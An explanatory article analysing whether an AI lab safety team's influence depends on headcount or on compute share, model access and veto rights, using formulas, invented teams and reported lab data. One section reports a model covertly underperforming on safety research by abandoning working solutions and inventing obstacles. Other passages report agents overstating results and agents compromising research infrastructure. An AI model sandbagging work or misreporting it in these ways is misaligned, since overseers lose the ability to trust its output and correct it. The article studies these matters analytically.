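# Compute, Model Access and Decision Rights Versus Staff Size as Sources of a Safety Team's Influence in an AI Lab

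## The claim and the terms it depends on

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety team is the staff whose main job is to reduce severe harm from its AI through research, testing or safeguards. Other researchers do capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. A simple way to judge how much weight a lab gives to safety is to count the people on its safety team.

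That count meant more when people did all the research. Labs now hand much of the work to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human direction. Taken together, several writers' arguments amount to the claim that a safety team's size matters less than three other things once agents can do much of a lab's research. The first is the team's compute share, the fraction of the lab's computing power ("compute") that it can direct. The second is how early it can use the strongest internal models, meaning models that staff can use and the public cannot. The third is its decision rights, the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out or check a given decision, and above all the power to stop a training run or a release.

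### How people and chips become research

Much of a lab's research consists of finding an improvement and getting it into the next main model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then integrate the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any of these points can hold up all the others. Safety research involves similar steps. A team that wants to know whether a new training method makes models more honest has to choose the method, write the code, train one small model with it and one without, question both, and decide whether the difference is real.

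Training the two small models in that example takes experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to train or modify models in their work. If agents write the code and read the results, running those agents takes inference compute, the computing power that runs an already trained model. Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes the two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which presents an economic model of automated research where "compute" means inference compute only. Tadepalli warns that the model therefore leaves out the case where agents are plentiful but a shortage of experiment compute holds up the research.

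The two kinds of compute can partly substitute for each other. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, used Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 as the researcher at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. A fourth version was not allowed to pause between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the current experiment had finished. The more tokens the researcher generated, the better its results. So a team short of experiment compute can get more from each experiment by using inference compute for planning and analysis. There must be a limit, since a team with agents and no experiment compute can plan the honesty study but cannot run it.

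Most research compute goes to exploration. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to other work, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These figures measure spending rather than calculations, and the OpenAI figure predates the heavy use of agents, so it doesn't show how a lab now splits its chips between running agents and running experiments. It does indicate that managers could, in principle, divide most of the budget among teams.

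### Research influence and decision influence

"Influence" can mean two things here. Research influence is the share of a lab's research effort that the team directs toward safety. Decision influence is how much the team's presence changes what the lab does.

A team can have a lot of research influence and very little decision influence. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, imagines ten worried employees at a careless company. They have perhaps 3% of its compute and can build whatever they like for use within their team, but colleagues outside the team will roll back any safeguard that makes their work harder. A committee that does no research but can refuse a release has only decision influence.

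Research influence is the easier of the two to measure, because a lab can add up hours and chips. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, documented workweeks on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved over from other work. This figure measures effort, and a company could reach it without changing any of its releases.

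Measuring decision influence means comparing what a lab did with what it would have done without its safety team, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause is evidence that the company was willing to stop, but the safety team may not have influenced the decision, because a security breach of this kind might have led OpenAI to pause without the team.

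### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. AI agents can do most of the tasks that make up AI research.
2. Compute sets the number of agents at work.
3. So a team's research output follows its compute and the quality of its models, and hardly depends on the size of its staff.
4. Research changes what a lab does only if someone with authority acts on it.
5. So a safety team's influence comes from compute, model access and authority.

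Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims about how research gets done, and measurements inside labs could show them to be false. Step 4 is about organisations, so the evidence for it has to come from how companies and other institutions make decisions. The conclusion depends on the first three steps for research influence and on the fourth for decision influence.

**Agents can do most research tasks.** Anthropic comes close to saying this in *When AI builds itself* (2026). It argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents now do well. Anthropic also grants that people, for now, are better at choosing problems and judging which results to trust. The word "most" is still partly a forecast, since OpenAI estimates that its agents in October 2026 finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

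**Compute sets the number of agents.** Forecasters often assume this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supposes that a constant fraction of inference compute goes to research, that any extra compute goes to running more copies of the model, and that research effort grows in line with the number of copies. If an agent costs $500 a day to run (an invented price), a team with $100,000 a day can run 200 agents, and a team with twice the money can run 400, regardless of who is on the staff. It is less certain that 400 agents would find out twice as much. Tadepalli allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, in which case doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

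**Output hardly depends on staff.** This does not follow from the two steps before it without a further condition, and Tadepalli's model helps to show what the condition is. The model divides research into tasks that agents can do and tasks that only people can do, and it treats the tasks as complements, so that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Write L for the number of researchers, α for the share of tasks that agents can do, and σ for how easily the output of one task replaces that of another (a number between 0 and 1). However much compute there is, research output cannot rise above

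L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The ceiling is then about six times what the people would produce alone when agents can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when they can do 90%. L multiplies the whole expression, so doubling the staff doubles the ceiling. Tadepalli wrote the model for a whole developer. If it also holds for one team, staff size matters little only while agents do most of the work and the team has too little compute to come near its ceiling. A team with very few people and a great many chips could be limited by that ceiling.

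Model quality matters in this step because quantity does not replace it. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that many copies of a weak model likewise would not outdo a strong one. OpenAI's staff seem to value good models highly. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

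**Research needs someone with authority to act on it.** OpenAI says that people there still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A finding that a model deceives its users won't delay deployment unless one of those people decides to delay it. Their authority may be formal, meaning a right written in a rule or charter, or real, meaning effective control over what the lab decides.

Stated this way, the step is hard to deny, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Somebody with authority has to act, but that person need not be on the safety team. A team with no formal power could get its way by persuading the chief executive. The conclusion that the team's own authority matters also requires that persuasion often fails, presumably most often when acting on the research would cost the lab money or slow it down. That is an assumption about how labs behave under pressure, and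 the argument depends on it as much as on any claim about agents.

No single author appears to have stated all five steps. The nearest is a 2026 essay, *AI safety has 12 months left*. It argues that safety-minded staff have had leverage over labs because they could threaten to leave, that this threat weakens as AI takes over their work, and that every constraint on the labs' behaviour other than compute is either gone or running out. The argument is about employees' bargaining power, not how much research a team can do. The essay does not set out which decisions a safety team should control, and it expresses doubt that labs can fully automate safety research. Readers disagreed with it in several ways. One thought that safety researchers had no leverage to lose, a view another called "really, really false". A third expected the balance to shift only when AI replaces the star capabilities researchers,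 by which time it would be too late.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes a plan for a company with minimal commitment to safety, in which a small internal team directs a limited amount of compute towards reducing the risk. The team has compute but lacks authority.

### Three invented teams

The table compares three forms a safety team might take in a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers. Each compute share is a share of all the lab's research compute, including both inference and experiments. The last column is calculated assuming the lab spends $5 billion a year on research compute, about what Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

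| Team | People | Share of research compute | Veto over releases | Compute per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | No | $50 million |
| B | 100 | 1% | No | $500,000 |
| C | 10 | 1% | Yes | $5 million |

Suppose also that all three teams would get each new internal model on the same day, so they do not differ in model access. Team C could veto only public releases, not training or internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the lab, including to build later models.

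Team B ranks first by staff size. If research output follows compute, Team A produces close to ten times as much safety research as Team B with a tenth of the people, but it depends on others to act on that research. Team C can act, at least at the point of release, but it has a tenth of Team A's means for finding out when it should. Team B has 100 people who can check results, argue with colleagues and notice what is happening elsewhere in the lab, and all of that counts for almost nothing in the five steps.

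The argument ranks Team B last, since Team A has more compute and Team C has the same compute as Team B plus a veto. It treats both compute and authority as sources of influence but does not set their relative weights, so it leaves open whether Team A or Team C would have the most influence over what the lab does.

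## How much research a team gets from staff and from compute

Team A has an advantage over Team B only if its agents do real research. If they mostly failed, or had to wait for a person to tell them what to try next, Team A would have ten researchers and a lot of compute it couldn't put to good use. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish relevant measurements.

### How much of the work agents do

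By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June the ratio was below one. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, so an agent that runs around the clock adds three a day. The human count covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Because this figure is per researcher, it may not be strictly comparable with one measured per workday of human labour.

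Both numbers measure activity. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in the same time. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that nobody has shown that 3.1 times the running time gives 3.1 times the scientific output.

Success rates are a closer measure of output. Besides the 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from the same OpenAI report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news story, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories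 and others are single kinds of task.

| Work handed to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Agents do best at reading existing material and reporting on it, and worst at building software that other work depends on. The 29% is a problem for a safety team because a test of whether a model deceives its users often needs an environment to run in.

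These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the kinds of tasks they chose changed during the year. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better delegation could both explain the improvement. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

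Agents can handle only much shorter tasks if they are required to succeed 80% of the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Which standard matters depends on how much work a failure causes. A 50% success rate is useful if an automatic test catches failures, because the team can simply run the agent again, but it may save little time if a person has to read the work to find out whether the agent failed.

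Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. According to a Chinese news story, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned each category a level of automation. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

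The premise that agents can do most research tasks was true at Anthropic in August only if "do" means taking a substantial part rather than taking the lead. The share is changing fast, and a model graded it, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

### How much faster research goes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

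The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other labs (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote in a reply that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

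Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerates their work mainly by assisting them, with fully autonomous contributions still playing a smaller role. METR's evidence is therefore good evidence that agents raise a safety team's output, but much weaker evidence that the team could do without the people.

Individual productivity is a poor guide to the pace of the whole lab. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the lab is improving its models only twice as fast, then either staff overestimate the benefit or something else, such as a shortage of compute or good ideas, limits what their extra output can achieve. Both explanations are plausible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For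 Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits its unusually fast gains in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text) during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records, up to August, of improvements on seven optimisation problems, including the training of a small language model and the chess engine Stockfish. Language models had contributed to improvements on two of the problems, but none of the seven showed a clear change in the rate of improvement like those in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Labs keep many of their best methods secret, so the public record may lag behind their internal progress.

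METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) separated the effect of the model from that of the person by randomly assigning participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. On a task like this, a team confined to the older model would need nearly twice the human hours to keep up, which supports including model quality in the third step of the argument. However, this was a small pilot on a single task with an easily measured outcome, and progress on most safety questions is harder to measure.

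### When agents work alone

Agents have done much worse when researchers asked them for a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although Epoch spent thousands of dollars on experiments. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

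*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

In both studies the agents had the means to carry out the research and still fell short. That counts against the idea that compute alone produces results, at least with the models of mid-2026. But the evidence is limited, because two research questions and one training method are a tiny sample, and thousands of dollars is very little compared with a lab's research budget.

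OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to the Russian account, the company asked them who had come up with the central ideas behind its recent models. Researchers in safety and in post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) said that all of the ideas came from people. Staff in pretraining said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

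Progress in mathematics is one reason that researcher might be right to doubt it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgrade to one model suddenly brought a stream of answers to long-standing questions. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. But safety research may not see the same jump at the same time, because a mathematical proof is easier to check than a claim about whether a model is honest.

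### Safety's share of a lab's workdays

The evidence so far leaves room for agents to change the balance between staff and compute, and a short formula makes it possible to say by how much. Safety's share of all the research workdays in a lab is

(h + q × s × r × H) / (H + r × H)

Here h is the number of safety staff, H is the total number of researchers, s is the safety team's share of compute, and r is the number of agent-workdays per human workday. The term q is the quality of agents' work on safety, where 1 means that an agent-workday on safety is worth as much as any other workday. The numerator adds the safety staff's workdays to their agents' workdays, and the denominator adds up all workdays, human and agent.

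In the invented lab, H is 1,000. Team A has 10 people and 10% of the compute, and Team B has 100 people and 1%. If q is 1 and r is 3.1, Team A's agents supply 0.10 × 3.1 × 1,000 = 310 workdays for each day that its staff work. Its 10 people bring that to 320, or 7.8% of the lab's total of 4,100. Team B gets 100 workdays from its staff and 31 from agents, for a total of 131, or 3.2% of the lab's total.

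| Agent-workdays per human workday (r) | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3.1 | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| 5.7 | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 1.1% |

Without agents, a safety team's share of the research equals its share of the staff. As agents multiply, it moves towards the team's share of compute. The two teams have equal shares at r = 1, a level that OpenAI passed in June. Team C, with 10 people and 1% of the compute, has 1.0% in every row because its shares of staff and compute are the same.

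The formula also implies that, in a lab of this size, one extra percentage point of compute is worth the same as 10 × r extra safety researchers. That is 31 people at the August level of agent use and 57 at the October level. A safety lead choosing between 20 more people and one more point of compute should have preferred the people at the start of the year and the compute by August.

All of this assumes that agent-workdays and human workdays are interchangeable one for one. OpenAI's unit counts running time, so it doesn't support that assumption. Suppose an agent-workday is worth only a third of a human workday, in both capabilities and safety research. Then 3.1 agent-workdays do the work of about one person, and the teams tie again on the August figure. On the October figure, Team A would still lead, by 6.9% to 4.1%. Nobody has published a conversion rate between the two, and it surely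 differs between watching a training run and deciding what to study.

The formula also makes smaller simplifications. It equates the team's share of compute with its share of agent-workdays, which would be wrong if the safety team used a larger share of its chips for training than other teams did. It counts every researcher equally and doesn't deduct the time people spend directing agents and checking their work.

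### If agents cannot stand in for people

A worse problem arises if some tasks need a person no matter how many agents a team has. The table applies Tadepalli's model, which treats human tasks and agent tasks as complements, to the two teams and gives each team's daily output in human workdays. It assumes that people can do any task and that agents are as good as people at the tasks they can do. "Partly" means Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for how easily one task's output replaces another's. "Not at all" means a value of zero, where every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

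| Tasks agents can do | Can plenty of one task make up for a shortage of another? | A, r = 3.1 | B, r = 3.1 | A, r = 100 | B, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Does not arise | 320 | 130 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 90% | Partly | 290 | 130 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 90% | Not at all | 100 | 130 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | Partly | 50 | 130 | 60 | 430 |

In the third row, a tenth of every project needs a person, so Team A's 10 people can do the human part of at most 100 workdays of research. Team A has 310 agent-workdays available but can use only 90 of them. Team B's 100 people can support 1,000 workdays, so it would need far more agents before a shortage of people limited its output. When r rises to 100, Team A gains nothing, and Team B produces ten times as much as Team A. More agents then make staff more valuable, which is the opposite of the argument's prediction.

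At r = 3.1, Team A gets more research done if agents can do more than about 71% of the tasks under Tadepalli's value, or more than about 92% in the strict case. In Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the work in August, well below either threshold. But the index records how staff use Claude, and they may not yet give it every task it could do, so it can't be used to tell whether a lab is above either threshold.

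Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied the strict case to programming in a post whose conclusions others at METR dispute. One reader spelled out his point that if writing code takes half of people's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up in coding can more than double the useful code they produce. Another reader described something similar in product development, where their team could test more ideas at a lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

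At r = 3.1, each of Team A's researchers has 31 agent-workdays to use every day, which means directing about ten agents running day and night. That is heavy use but plausible, since more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 16 agents at once by mid-October, according to the Russian account. At r = 100, each person would have to keep more than 300 agents busy around the clock, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without handing most of the supervision to other agents.

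### If experiments run short

A team can also have more agents than experiments for them to work on. Suppose the lab has enough experiment compute to train 1,000 small models a week, of which Team A can train 100 and Team B can train 10. The honesty study from the start of this reference needs two trained models, so Team A can run 50 such studies a week and Team B can run five, however many people or agents each team has. Team B would have one study a week for every 20 of its researchers.

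A shortage of compute for experiments makes extra agents less useful but makes a team's share of compute more important, provided that the share includes compute for experiments. If it doesn't, the formula counts agent-workdays that the team cannot turn into experiments. A team with good judgement can do more with limited compute, because it picks better experiments and so needs fewer of them. This is one way Team B's extra people can be useful.

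OpenAI says that compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as others are removed. Active experimenters there each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any other time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company's compute also grew, so the record doesn't show which of the two caused the increase. METR saw no evidence that a lack of experiment compute would block further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, though it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. That finding applies to the company as a whole, and a team with 1% of the chips could run short long before the company does.

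### Agents that do worse work on safety

So far q has been 1. Agents might do worse on safety research because they do best on tasks with clear right answers, and much safety research has none. A model might also do poorer work without disclosing it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did this on some safety research.

OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so OpenAI used matched coding tasks to test whether the stated purpose of the work affected its performance. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison, so the gap is not a fixed feature of OpenAI's models or of the tasks.

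The poorer work coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about what it was doing. OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that something in that stage encouraged it, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Dividing 10 by 16 gives a q of about 0.63. With r at 3.1, this lowers Team A's share from 7.8% to 5.0% and Team B's from 3.2% to 2.9%. This q is only illustrative, because it comes from one model on a selected set of tasks, and completing 63% as many graded items is not the same as doing 63% as much useful research. The same method would give a q of about 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

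Team A keeps its lead in this example, and would keep it even if quality were quite low. The teams tie when q × r equals 1, so Team A stays ahead as long as q is above 0.32 at r = 3.1, or above 0.18 at r = 5.7. But lower quality reduces Team A's output by a larger share, because agents do 97% of its work and only 24% of Team B's. A q of 0.63 cuts Team A's output by over a third and Team B's by about a tenth. A flaw in the model would also affect all of Team A's agents at once, whereas 100 people are unlikely to share the same reluctance.

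As the word "covert" in OpenAI's title suggests, an agent's underperformance can be hard to detect. A team can count an agent's refusals and give those tasks to someone else, but if the agent hands in a weak result with a plausible excuse, the team may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it. Team A could then believe it was getting 320 workdays of research when it was getting 205. To know its q, a team would have to repeat something like OpenAI's comparison for every new model it used, on the kinds of tasks it gives to agents.

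## Control of a share of a lab's compute

The formula for safety's share of workdays treats the team's compute share, s, as a single number and assumes the team can use all of it as it likes. In practice, compute comes with conditions, so two teams that are each allocated 10% may be able to do very different amounts of research.

A team controls compute if it can choose what to run on it without outside approval for each use. A team that has to apply for chips project by project doesn't control them, even if its applications usually succeed. It also doesn't control chips that the lab uses for safety work specified by someone else. To state how much compute a team controls, a lab would have to give a percentage, what it is a percentage of, what type of work the compute can do, where the team's jobs stand in the queue, how good the chips are, and who may take them back.

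### How much 20% can be

Suppose a lab has 100,000 identical chips in the year it promises its safety team 20% of its compute, and then doubles its number of chips every year for three years. Each year, half the chips serve customers and half do research. Over the four years, the lab has 1.5 million chip-years of compute, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year. The table shows how many chip-years the team gets under five readings of the promise.

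| What "20%" means | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Fraction of all the lab's compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |
| 20% of research compute, every year | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 10% |
| 20% of the original 100,000 chips, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original chips each year for four years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
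| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, the team gets 15 times as much compute as under the least generous, and 20 times as much in the first year. A share of the chips owned on a fixed date also becomes a smaller fraction of the lab's compute as the lab grows. In the third row, the team keeps all its chips, but its share of the lab's compute falls from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year.

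The type of compute determines what the team can do with it. A cluster set up for training may not be convenient for running hundreds of agents. A lab could truthfully report that its safety team had 20% of the inference compute used in research even if the team had almost no compute for experiments.

Labs have more jobs than chips, so a team's priority in the queue also affects how often its jobs wait or get interrupted. A team with low priority probably loses its chips most often just before a release, when capabilities teams are busiest and the safety team has the most to test. The age of the chips matters too, because older chips do less work per hour and may lack the memory to run the newest internal model.

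These conditions compound. In the second row of the table, the team has 10,000 of the lab's 50,000 research chips in the first year. If 2,500 of them are old chips that work at a third of the speed, the team has the equivalent of about 8,300 new ones. If more urgent jobs also displace the team's work 40% of the time, that falls to about 5,000. The team's 20% share of research compute is then effectively about 10%, before counting any work lost when a training run stops halfway.

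Which projects a safety team can start depends on who can take back its compute and how soon. If executives can reassign the chips every three months, a team that starts a six-month experiment risks losing them before it finishes. The team may sensibly choose smaller studies it can finish within the quarter, even when the longer experiment would answer a more important question.

### Compute per head

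The simplest way to divide compute is to give every researcher the same amount. A team's share of compute then equals its share of the staff, so s = h/H. Putting this into the formula, with q at 1, gives

(h + r × h) / (H + r × H) = h/H

If a lab gives every researcher the same amount of compute for running agents, a team with 10% of the researchers does 10% of the research, whether each person runs one agent or a hundred. The argument that compute matters more than staff then fails, because a team can get more compute only by adding staff.

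OpenAI's spending figures suggest that a safety team may gain compute for running agents when it gains staff. In October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI. In mid-August the figures were a little over $600 and $7,000. If 20 people joined the safety team and each used as much as the median researcher did in October, the team would use another $48,000 of inference compute a day, or $12 million over a working year of 250 days. The cost to OpenAI is presumably lower, since list prices are what customers pay.

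However, these figures show what people used, not what the company entitled them to. Usage also varies widely. Ten researchers at the 90th percentile together use $230,000 a day, about as much as 96 researchers at the median. So a small team can match a much larger one on inference compute if its members are heavy users and the lab allows it.

If the lab doesn't cap how much each team uses AI agents, a team's output is limited by how many agents its people can usefully direct, which favours a large staff. If the cap is tight, the team's output depends on whoever sets the cap. Spending figures alone can't show whether a cap was limiting a team's work.

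Agents also account for only part of the research budget. At $2,400 a day, a researcher uses $600,000 worth of agents over a working year. The invented lab spends $5 billion a year on research compute and has 1,000 researchers, an average of $5 million each. Even if it gave every researcher that $600,000 for agents, it would still have most of its compute to divide in some other way. Team B has only $500,000 per person, so at list prices it couldn't afford to match the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents for each member, even if it ran no experiments.

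A lab could easily mix the two approaches. Suppose it hands out a fraction p of its compute equally per head and assigns the rest by other means. Moving one researcher onto the safety team from elsewhere in the lab then adds

1 + p × r

workdays of safety research a day: the person's own, plus those of the agents that come with them. At the October level of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, the new member adds one workday if p is zero, 3.3 if p is 40%, and 6.7 if the lab divides everything per head. Staff size becomes more valuable as agents multiply, provided that compute follows people.

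### Compute by project and by executive ranking

OpenAI does not seem to divide its experiment compute in proportion to headcount. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, covers how he ranks 300 internal research projects and helps decide which get compute. The podcast gives the lab's size as 500 people, which would be fewer than two per project on average.

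Allocating compute by project weakens the link between a team's staff size and its share of compute. A team of ten with one excellent idea can, in principle, get more than a team of 100 with none. A larger team can still submit more proposals, but if it submits its best ideas first, the later ones are weaker, so it gains less than its size suggests. Who judges the proposals, and by what standard, becomes important.

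OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that over several months executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas. Staff on the image and video models DALL-E and Sora felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that for anyone outside the central teams, getting resources "becomes increasingly political".

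Chen rejected this description, saying that long-term foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, because a company can use most of its compute for long-term research and still give a particular project too little to be useful.

Having too little compute can be almost as bad as having none. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a month to show whether a method works on large models, a team with 300 chips has to wait more than three months for the result, if the lab lets it keep the chips that long, or test a smaller model and hope that the result carries over.

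Much safety research studies language models, and most of the complaints in The Irish Times came from outside that field, so they are weak evidence about how safety projects fare. But they show that a whole line of research can fall in the ranking when the company's priorities change. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. A safety team whose compute depends on an executive's ranking keeps its share only while its work ranks high enough.

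### What ten people could get

*Ten people on the inside*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris, describes a scenario in which ten worried employees at a careless AI company have 3% of its compute. They have little political capital, and they keep their place by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. In the comments in early 2025, safety researchers argued about, among other things, how far a safety team might rank below other teams.

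Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped develop the essay's ideas, began with staff numbers, by which ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would be expected to get 1% of the compute. Greenblatt then argued for a higher figure, because much of what the team wanted would be obviously reasonable and have several justifications. For example, the team might monitor some of the company's internal use of AI or train a model to give forecasts and advice. Managers with no interest in misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might approve such projects for their own reasons.

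Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but adjusted it down to about 0.3%. He reasoned that safety teams need less compute than teams that train large models. He also thought the ten's work would probably be less useful to the company than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, suggested multiplying a lab's spending on compute by 3% and asking whether a rushed and careless company would give that much to people working on a problem it didn't care about. On the invented lab's budget, 3% is $150 million a year, or $15 million for each of the ten. The table gives the three figures for that lab at the October level of agent use.

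| Share of research compute | Compute per year | Agent-workdays per day | Safety's share of all workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $150 million | 171 | 2.7% |
| 1% | $50 million | 57 | 1.0% |
| 0.3% | $15 million | 17 | 0.4% |

These are guesses about an imaginary company, and nobody in the discussion offered data from a real one. Although they were arguing about compute, Greenblatt and Shah both took the team's share of the staff as the natural starting point. They disagreed about whether a careless company would find the team's work useful, which is the sort of judgement an executive makes when ranking projects.

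Shah and Greenblatt also agreed that the share of compute the group could get depends on who the ten people are. Shah thought a well-chosen group might get 1%, though 3% still seemed unlikely, and saw no reason to assume the group would be well chosen. Greenblatt accepted that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is uncommon among safety researchers.

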